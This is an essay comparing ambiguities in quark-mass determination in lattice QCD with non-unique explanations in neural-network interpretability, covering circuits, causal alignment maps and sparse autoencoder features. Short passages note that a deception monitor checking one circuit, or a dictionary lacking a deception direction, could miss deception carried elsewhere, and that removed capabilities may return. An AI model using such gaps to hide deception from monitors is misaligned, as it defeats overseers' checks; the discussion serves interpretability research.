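| Quark | Lattice value (MeV) | After the shift (MeV) |
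|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.20 | 0 |
| Down | 4.69 | 3.66 |
| Strange | 92.74 | 92.69 |

It may seem odd that the pion's mass survives this. At lowest order its square is proportional to m_u + m_d, which has fallen by 47%. The second-order terms make up the difference. Alexandrou, Finkenrath and colleagues (2020), in *Ruling Out the Massless Up-Quark Solution to the Strong CP Problem*, write the pion mass as

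m_π² = β₁(m_u + m_d) + β₂ m_s(m_u + m_d) + …,

where β₁ and β₂ are constants. The shift multiplies m_u + m_d by (1 + λm_s), so it adds λβ₁ m_s(m_u + m_d) to the first term. This has exactly the same form as the second term. Replacing β₂ with β₂ − λβ₁ therefore cancels the change, and as long as β₂ is unknown, nobody can tell the two descriptions apart from the pion's mass.

If the up quark were massless, the second-order terms would have to supply nearly half of the pion's squared mass, whereas physicists normally expect corrections of about 25% or less. This made a massless up quark look unlikely but did not exclude it.

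### How physicists removed the ambiguity

One way to resolve the ambiguity was to add an assumption. Ai describes how Kaiser and Leutwyler combined chiral perturbation theory with an expansion in 1/N_c, where N_c is the number of colours in the theory (three in reality). The combined expansion does not allow the Kaplan–Manohar shift. Together with data from other particles, this counted strongly against a massless up quark, but the argument depended on the expansion being valid.

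Lattice QCD provided a better answer because it has no free second-order constants. In the full theory, the quark masses and the strength of the force determine β₁ and β₂. The Kaplan–Manohar shift is not a symmetry of QCD, so a simulation with the shifted masses would produce different hadrons.

Early studies used the lattice to calculate the missing constants. *Is the up-quark massless?* did this with only two kinds of quark among the short-lived pairs inside hadrons, and found a massless up quark strongly disfavoured if the result carried over to the real world. *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (2010) instead combined meson data with a precise lattice value for m_s/m_ud. The meson data restrict the ratios m_u/m_d and m_s/m_d to an ellipse, but the ambiguity leaves their position along it undetermined. Adding the lattice value fixed that position and excluded a massless up quark by 22.1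 standard deviations.

Alexandrou and colleagues tested the idea more directly. If the up quark were massless, β₂/β₁ would have to be about 5 per GeV, which is the size of λ above in different units. The pion's mass would then depend noticeably on the strange quark's mass, even though a pion contains no strange quarks apart from short-lived pairs. In one pair of simulations, the group lowered the strange mass from 98 to 79 MeV. A ratio of 5 per GeV would have made the pion about 12 MeV lighter, but its mass went from 386 to 387 MeV. Each pion mass has an error of 16 MeV, but nearly all of this comes from the grid spacing, which both simulations share, so it hardly affects the comparison.

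From all their simulations, they obtained β₂/β₁ = 0.63 ± 0.39 per GeV. The simulated pions were at least twice as heavy as real ones, and the group did not repeat the calculation on finer grids, though it did allow for grid effects. The result also rules out a related possibility, that the up quark is massless and only appears to have a mass because of gluon effects called instantons.

### Many perfect explanations of a tiny network

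Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, which might let them avoid this problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, for example:

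- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Explaining the network requires identifying which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers first tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started with the algorithm instead of the circuit. They took two of 56 possible formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both formulas had placements that passed every interchange intervention, 159 in total.

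The total exaggerates the disagreement because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different calculations and the standard causal test gave both a perfect score on the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Simplicity did not single out one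 explanation either.

Later theoretical work accepts that such tests leave more than one possible answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment may connect the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

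### When the alignment map can do anything

Causal alignment needs a map that translates the network's activations into the variables of the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only rotations of the activation space, which assumes that the network stores each variable along certain directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

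- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt, although Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to satisfying them.

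The proof works because each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table that assigns each input the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can translate the new value into activations that produce the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, so we can't use the perfect score to infer how the network works.

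Nobody could build such a table for every possible text, so the theorem might not have mattered in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on real language models. The models' task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses between them. The maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can.

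A further experiment exposed the problem by using test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The flexible map failed on these sentences, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. Tests on new inputs of the same general kind are not enough, because the maps passed those.

As a model with 410 million weights learned the task, the accuracy of the best rotation rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues thought this might favor rotations but could not give a formal reason to prefer them. Some rotations also scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

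Some independent evidence supports restricting the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though there were examples in small networks. But *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models use more complicated representations. It also shows that linear maps can mislead by combining causally unrelated features into a direction that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a map somewhat more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

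### How much of a group of neurons is necessary

Researchers can exhaustively examine one proposed explanation of a language model, even though they cannot list every possible explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which gave a model a two-step riddle based on *The Lion King*. The model normally answered "Scar", but it answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

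Yavuz ran similar experiments on smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Each question had two steps. For example, to work out who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to find the main character (Simba) and then the killer (Scar). Yavuz copied the 12 activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. The answer counted as changed if the model gave the intermediate name a higher score than the correct one.

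| Model | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest sufficient subset | Two subsets with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 questions |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last two columns cover only the questions whose answer the full group changed. Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. Changing an answer rarely required the full group, and in 17 of 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

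The neurons' effects mostly added up, so several subsets could each change the answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose that changing an answer takes 4 points and each of the 12 neurons contributes 1. Any four neurons would then be enough, and there are 495 ways to choose them, but they would all be parts of one shared signal. Additive effects would also explain why Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

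Another experiment in the same study gives a stronger reason for caution. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and new ones. But replacing the 12 activations with those from a different capital question had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. They probably contribute something general that the model needs to answer, even though the zeroing results would usually be taken as evidence that they help it recall capitals.

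These studies are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and no model larger than 1.7 billion weights. They also cover only subsets of the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, so a search of the whole model could find more alternatives, but not fewer.

### Different circuits, perhaps the same calculation

Searches of whole models find more alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off.

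The usual check of whether a circuit is necessary would have missed the second circuit. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. This made the first circuit look indispensable, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it.

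Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion by comparing what circuits do as well as which connections they contain. They studied how models continue a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, then made a set of examples from each band and a fifth set that mixed all four. They used an automatic method to extract three circuits for each set in each of five models, 75 in all.

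The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but most of the variation came from repeating the extraction on new examples. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, between 39% and 79%.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered:

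- They took the connections found for only one band and added them to a core common to all five sets. This improved performance on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the original band.
- The connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
- Swapping internal activations between bands indicated that the model represents rare and common words in interchangeable ways.

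A method that never finds differences would produce the same results, so the researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. They first confirmed that, in six of these models, the two rules relied on different parts of the model. Their tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

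One result for copying seems to conflict with this. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern did not appear for subject–verb agreement. Their tests could also miss differences smaller than about one to three percentage points, or differences between features inside the same component.

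Makou and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that current methods cannot single out one list of connections, but the two groups disagree about whether these methods can single out one calculation. Makou and colleagues have the better evidence, because two circuits with little overlap may still calculate the same way. But their circuits shared far more connections than the pair in GPT-2, whose overlap Chen and colleagues had deliberately reduced, so their conclusion may not apply to that pair.

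### When any working explanation will do

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. This view is often reasonable. For example, if steering along a direction stops a model from revealing personal data, the developer can confirm this by reading the outputs, whether or not another direction would have worked equally well.

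Under the Kaplan–Manohar ambiguity, physicists could predict the same meson masses at second order from either set of quark masses, provided that they used the matching constants. But the choice mattered for the strong CP problem, because only the set with a massless up quark would solve it. Rival explanations can be used interchangeably when they agree about the thing one wants to know.

For AI models, this covers most uses that someone can check directly, such as steering, correcting a specific error or flagging inputs similar to those already tested, but it covers predictions about new situations much less well. In Yavuz's experiments, the 12 neurons chosen for one two-step question had nearly the same effects when the question was rephrased, but only weak effects on other questions.

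The reply is weakest when a developer wants to establish that a model can no longer do something. Suppose deleting a circuit stops a model from giving instructions for making a weapon. If the model can also produce them through other connections, a small amount of further training might restore the ability. Evidence that one explanation works doesn't rule out others. Similarly, a monitor that checks one circuit for signs of deception could miss deception that runs through other connections.

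### What could play the part of QCD

In chiral perturbation theory, the second-order constants were free, so researchers could adjust them to offset a change in the quark masses. QCD removes this freedom because the constants follow from the masses. Causal alignment has a similar weakness because researchers choose the map between the algorithm and the network, and can adjust it to fit a different algorithm. The equivalent of QCD would be a theory that predicts, from a network's structure and training, how it will encode a given variable. Researchers would then have to use the predicted map, and a wrong algorithm could fail the test.

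The network's weights cannot fill this role alone. They determine the result of every intervention, but Méloux and colleagues had all the weights and still found thousands of explanations. The up quark's mass is a parameter in the equations of QCD, but no weight in a network is labelled as a step in an algorithm. If two algorithms match a network under every possible intervention, it may be meaningless to ask which one the network really uses. Méloux and colleagues mention the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

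Until there is such a theory, researchers can narrow the choice with extra requirements, much as Kaiser and Leutwyler did for quarks. The most common requirement is that maps be linear, but this relies on an assumption about how models store information. If the assumption is wrong, researchers would miss real variables. Requiring a map to work on unfamiliar names is better, because the network can fail that test. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and that researchers should judge explanations by several criteria at once.

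Researchers can test whether a method finds the right answer, when there is one, by applying it to models with a known mechanism, like those Makou and colleagues trained. These models are the closest thing interpretability has to a particle of known mass, but they are small and their rules are simple, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on a large model that represents its variables differently.

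## Finding what stays the same when the description changes

When several descriptions fit the evidence equally well, researchers can still rely on what all of them have in common. They can find it by changing the convention and checking which results stay the same. For quark masses, the simplest such result is the ratio of two masses.

### Why a ratio of quark masses needs no scheme

Let Z be the factor that turns a quark's MS-bar mass into its bare mass. Gluons interact with every kind of quark in the same way, so in QCD alone Z is the same for all of them:

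m_s,bare = Z · m_s(μ) and m_ud,bare = Z · m_ud(μ),

where m_ud is the mean of the up and down masses. Dividing one equation by the other removes Z:

m_s(μ)/m_ud(μ) = m_s,bare/m_ud,bare.

A different scheme of this type has a different Z, which cancels in the same way. The scale μ cancels too, because changing it raises or lowers every quark mass by the same percentage.

The cancellation works only if both masses refer to the same scale. The usual table values for bottom and charm, each at its own scale, give a ratio of 4.183/1.273 = 3.29. At a common scale of 3 GeV, the ratio is 4.513/0.989 = 4.56, and it would stay the same at another common scale. The cancellation also fails for pole masses, because the on-shell factor contains the quark's own mass and so differs between quarks. If both pole-mass series stop after the second correction, the ratio is about 2.8.

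Physicists can also remove the scale from a single mass. Solving the running equation gives m(μ) as a function of α_s(μ) multiplied by a constant M, which does not depend on the scale or the scheme. *FLAG Review 2024* calls this constant a natural choice for comparing lattice results, although most physicists still quote MS-bar masses by custom. M depends on how many kinds of quark the theory includes and on how one normalises the function, but neither choice affects the ratio of two masses.

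The ratio is also more precise than the masses. From the lattice results, Barnett and colleagues obtain

- m_ud = 3.397 ± 0.045 MeV, an error of 1.3%
- m_s = 92.74 ± 0.54 MeV, an error of 0.6%
- m_s/m_ud = 27.30 ± 0.08, an error of 0.3%.

Dividing the first two values also gives 27.30, but if their errors were independent, the error of the result would be about 0.4. Lattice groups get a much smaller error by calculating the ratio directly, because errors in the renormalisation factor cancel and errors in the grid spacing often partly cancel.

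Comparing mass ratios can help to locate a mistake. One of the two lattice results for m_ud that include charm pairs is 3.64 ± 0.09 MeV, well above all the others, but the ratios m_s/m_ud agree. Barnett and colleagues infer that at least one of the calculations probably has a problem with its renormalisation factors or its grid spacing.

The cancellation is exact only in QCD alone. Electromagnetism adds a contribution to Z that depends on the quark's charge. It still cancels in m_s/m_d, because both quarks have charge −1/3, but not in m_s/m_ud, which includes the up quark. The ratio also depends on how physicists define a world without electromagnetism, which is why Ishikawa and colleagues obtained values 1.2% apart in their two conventions. The lowest-order meson formulas show where this difference comes from. They imply

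m_s/m_ud = 2m_K²/m_π² − 1,

which gives 26.2 for a kaon mass of 497.6 MeV and 25.8 for 494.6 MeV, again a difference of about 1.2%.

### Dividing a hadron's mass into parts

A real hadron's mass includes effects of electromagnetism and of the difference between the up and down quark masses. If the two quarks had the same mass and no electric charge, they would be interchangeable, a property called *isospin symmetry*. Physicists often calculate a quantity X in this simpler world and then add two corrections:

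X = X_symmetric + X_up–down + X_electromagnetic.

Experiments determine only the sum, because nobody can switch electromagnetism off. Even in a calculation, switching it off is ambiguous. Electromagnetism makes the masses of quarks with different charges change with energy scale at slightly different rates, so a physicist who removes it while holding the masses fixed at a scale of 2 GeV gets a slightly different theory from one who holds them fixed at 3 GeV.

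Lattice groups used several conventions. The RM123 collaboration (2013), in *Leading isospin breaking effects on the lattice*, called its separation "conventional, although arbitrary". It later kept the MS-bar masses at 2 GeV fixed, whereas the BMW collaboration kept the squared masses of certain mesons fixed. *Inclusion of isospin breaking effects in lattice simulations* (2015) describes a third approach, attributing the whole mass difference between the Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ particles to the quark masses. Under a different convention, electromagnetism contributed at most 0.2 MeV of this difference of about 8 MeV, so the choice had little practical effect.

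The convention for separating the effects of the strong and electromagnetic forces matters more as calculations become more precise. For example, theorists calculate how hadrons affect the magnetism of the muon, then compare the total with experiment to look for unknown particles. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (2020) notes that only the full contribution, with both forces included, has an unambiguous definition. Two groups must therefore use the same convention to compare their QCD parts.

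In May 2023, physicists at an open workshop in Edinburgh agreed on one. The *Edinburgh Consensus* specifies the values of a few hadron properties in each simplified world. In pure QCD the charged pion has a mass of 135.0 MeV, the charged kaon 491.6 MeV and the neutral kaon 497.6 MeV. In the isospin-symmetric world both kaons have a mass of 494.6 MeV. Two heavier mesons fix the charm and bottom masses, and a pion decay constant of 130.5 MeV sets the overall energy scale. Subtraction then gives each correction (in MeV):

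| | Charged pion | Charged kaon | Neutral kaon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isospin-symmetric QCD | 135.0 | 494.6 | 494.6 |
| Different up and down masses | 0.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Electromagnetism | +4.6 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Measured mass | 139.6 | 493.7 | 497.6 |

If the workshop had chosen 491.4 MeV for the charged kaon in pure QCD, its two corrections would be −3.2 and +2.3 MeV, and the total would still be 493.7 MeV. Physicists set the split for these particles by agreement. They have to calculate it for any other hadron, such as the proton, but everyone who uses the same convention should get the same answer.

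The choice was partly constrained, because the participants wanted quantities that lattice groups can calculate precisely, while avoiding artificially large electromagnetic corrections and staying close to earlier practice. The pion decay constant was a compromise, because extracting it from the measured decay rate requires a correction for electromagnetic effects. The mass of the Ω would have been more natural in that respect, but most groups still simulate QCD without electromagnetism, where the decay constant is easier to use. A group can also calculate the Ω mass in the agreed world and use that value as its input instead, which is another way to locate the same world.

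*FLAG Review 2024* still ignores differences between conventions in most of its averages. It finds no significant discrepancy between the main conventions at present precision, and converting older results would require information that papers rarely include.

### Assigning shares of a model's behaviour

Statements such as "this component accounts for 80% of the behaviour" have the same weakness. Suppose a model scores 10 on some measure. Replacing component A's output with its average lowers the score to 5, replacing B's lowers it to 8, and replacing both lowers it to 4. Together, the two components account for 6 points. If the researcher replaces A first, A accounts for 5 of them and B for 1. If the researcher replaces B first, B accounts for 2 and A for 4. A's share is therefore 83% or 67%, depending on the order, and nothing in the model makes either order correct. Averaging over the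 two orders gives 75%, but the choice to average is also a convention.

"Removing" a component of a neural network is ambiguous in the same way as switching off electromagnetism, because the type of ablation can change the total as well as the shares. The problem is easier in physics because both corrections to a hadron's mass are usually around 1%, and *FLAG Review 2024* estimates that the effects left out of the sum are about 0.01%. The parts of a neural network can interact much more strongly, so different conventions may give very different shares.

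The results of exactly specified interventions do not have this problem. Any researcher with the model can confirm the scores of 10, 8, 5 and 4. A paper can also report a percentage if it states the replacement values and the order, and if readers compare it only with percentages calculated in the same way.

### When behaviour fixes a representation

A language model's behaviour partly determines its internal representations. The last layer turns a text x into a list of m activations, f(x), and the model's weights contain another list, g(y), for every possible next token y. The probability of y is

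p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes the sum:

ln [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

Now suppose that a second model, with lists f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities. Take m tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, and make these differences the rows of a matrix G. The same tokens give a matrix G* for the second model. Then G f(x) = G* f*(x) for every text, and therefore

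f(x) = A f*(x), with A = G⁻¹G*.

A single matrix A translates the second model's last layer into the first's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, set out the assumptions of this *linear identifiability* theorem:

- The two models give exactly equal probabilities for every text and token.
- In at least one model, the last-layer activations and the differences between token lists each span all m dimensions.
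- Both models have the same vocabulary and the same m.
- The result covers only the last layer, though the earlier layers may have completely different designs.

By the theorem, a model's behaviour determines which properties a linear probe can read from it, but not the angles between directions in its representation. If a linear probe w reads some property from the first model, then w · f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f*(x), so the probe Aᵀw reads it from the second model with exactly the same accuracy. But a matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns perpendicular directions into directions 45 degrees apart. Two concepts can therefore have perpendicular directions in one model but not in another with identical behaviour.

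Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirements that the models have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. The linear relation then holds only in the part of the activation space that affects the predictions. They prove that, under further conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none. For example, a linear function of a text's activations may give the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?". Directions that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another that makes the same predictions. This could be true of the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest".

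Separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, and approximate equality may not be enough. Training usually reduces the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, in which differences between very unlikely tokens hardly count. Nielsen and colleagues point out that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no matrix brings close together. A small difference between the models' *logits*, the scores before conversion to probabilities, does guarantee similar representations. The two measures satisfy

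(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (ln τ)²/τ] × (KL divergence),

where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001, so the factor in brackets is at least 53 million and the guarantee has almost no practical value. In an experiment with images, Nielsen and colleagues trained small models to imitate a larger one. A small model trained on the KL divergence lost the ability to separate visual attributes linearly, while one trained on the logits kept it.

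Most interpretability work concerns earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for these layers, assuming that every training run produces the same final output and that the rest of the network preserves distances between activations to within a factor of 1 + L. The representations from two runs then match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with a remaining error proportional to √(2L + L²). This error grows quickly, since the expression is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. The distortion is also difficult to measure in a real network.

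A rotation changes individual directions but preserves the angles between them. Nelson and colleagues show that *independent component analysis*, which looks for directions along which the activations vary as independently as possible, can remove most of the remaining freedom in choosing directions, leaving only their order and signs arbitrary. They also distinguish finding the same directions in different training runs from finding the real causes of the data, which requires further assumptions about how those causes produce the data. Two runs can produce the same direction even if it corresponds to nothing outside the model.

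### Which features return in another run

These theorems compare different models, but sparse autoencoders can describe a single model in more than one way. A number called the *seed* determines the random weights from which an autoencoder's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the training data and its order the same.

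A feature's position in the dictionary has no meaning, so feature 12 in one run may be feature 4,017 in another. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to pair each feature with one from the other run, choosing pairs whose directions were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the *cosine* of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

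By this standard, two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on that smaller model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another language model, given that description, could predict fairly well when the feature would be active. Yet the feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1. A clear label is therefore no evidence that a feature would appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

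The features that recur across training runs seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. They removed randomly chosen features of each kind, taking four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction of the activations and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. Stable features more often tracked phrases and grammatical roles, while unstable ones tended to track punctuation and fragments of words.

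The unstable features were not simply noise. Suppose a model uses a plane in its activation space. One run could describe points in the plane by how far north and east they lie, and another by how far northeast and northwest. The two runs would have no direction in common, even though they had found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2: the subspace that contained most of the unstable features in one run also described those of other runs well.

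They tested the explanation on artificial data, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that a shared plane can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2. The effective size of the subspaces in GPT-2 was about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an arbitrary direction's squared length, so overlap between these subspaces is weaker evidence than overlap between two planes.

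The stable fraction also depends on the training method. In the same GPT-2 layer, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had up to 81% stable features, compared with 52% for the main top-k version, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among the features still in use after training, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at the sparsity level they examined most closely, the penalty also reduced the number of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from under about 330 to about 600. Much of the percentage increase came from discarding features that were not shared. A feature that returns with every seed may still disappear when researchers change the training method.

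### Whether the same edit has the same effect

Two features can point in similar directions but be active on different inputs, so removing them may affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two networks that convert images into lists of numbers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, recorded the change δ in the network's output, and then did the same with the matching feature from another run, which gave a change δ*. The pair passed if

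Σ‖δ* − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Li sampled 640 features in each setting and compared each with its matches in four other runs:

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
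| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

The agreement was not due to chance. No feature passed the test when Li paired it with one from an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. But similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the test. If language models behave the same way, the 30% overlap in Llama would overstate how many features researchers could use interchangeably.

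Li also tried to reproduce the removal of a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other run. This hardly helped, though one might expect it to work if the two runs only divided the same subspace differently. Among the pairs with weaker matches, at most 11 passed in each setting. One possible reason is that an autoencoder's features switch on and off at particular thresholds, so two sets of features can cover the same plane even if no combination of one set is active on the same inputs as a feature in the other. The result doesn't contradict the findings on GPT-2, because Li studied image networks with a different kind of autoencoder, but it does mean that a shared subspace is not enough to make two dictionaries interchangeable.

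### Restating claims about AI models

Many claims about a model's internals have a version that depends less on the analyst's choices:

| Claim | What could change it | More stable version |
|---|---|---|
| "Feature 4,017 represents legal citations" | Seed, dictionary size, training method | A similar direction appears in 95 of 95 other runs, and removing it has nearly the same effect each time |
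| "The model represents these concepts at right angles" | Replacing the model with one that behaves identically | A linear probe can read each concept from the last layer |
| "This component accounts for 80% of the behaviour" | Replacement value, order of removal | Replacing its output with the average lowers the score from 10 to 5 |
| "These 50 features describe word fragments" | Seed | The activations that respond to word fragments lie mostly in a certain subspace |

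Steering results need little restatement when the description changes. Training the autoencoder with another random seed might have given Anthropic different features for evaluation awareness, but the effects it measured by steering with the features it used would still hold.

A direction's meaning is harder to restate. Even a direction that appears in all 95 other runs and is active on test scenarios could track exam-like formatting.

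Comparing dictionaries helps least with claims that a model lacks a feature. A direction for deception that is missing from one dictionary may appear in the next, as many interpretable features did in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Finding no such direction in any of 96 dictionaries would be stronger evidence than finding none in one, but all 96 would share the same training data and method, so they could all miss the same feature.

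## Comparing independent results and stating the uncertainty

Lattice calculations by different groups can also share errors, because the groups often reuse the same simulated gluon fields. Lattice physicists have published rules for deciding which calculations are good enough to use, how to combine them, and how much to increase the uncertainty when the results disagree.

### How lattice physicists rate a calculation

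Physicists set up the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG) in 2007 to tell non-specialists which lattice value to use for a given quantity. In *FLAG Review 2024*, the group rates the main sources of systematic error in each calculation. A green star means satisfactory control of the error, a green circle means a reasonable attempt that could be improved, and a red square means that control is unlikely. These are the main thresholds:

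| Source of error | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Pions heavier than real ones | Lightest pion below 200 MeV, at least three pion masses | Lightest pion from 200 to 400 MeV, at least three pion masses |
| Grid spacing | At least three spacings, two of them below 0.1 fm, with (largest/smallest)² ≥ 2 | At least two spacings, one of them below 0.1 fm, with (largest/smallest)² ≥ 1.4 |
| Size of the simulated box | (m_π/200 MeV)² e^(4 − m_πL) < 1 | (m_π/200 MeV)² e^(3 − m_πL) < 1 |
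| Renormalisation | No perturbation theory | Perturbation theory to at least one loop, with a reasonable estimate of the missing terms |

In the third row, m_π is the mass of the lightest simulated pion and L is the width of the box. If m_πL is 4, the box is four times as wide as the distance over which a pion's influence falls by a factor of e. FLAG also accepts alternatives, such as repeating the calculation in three boxes of different sizes.

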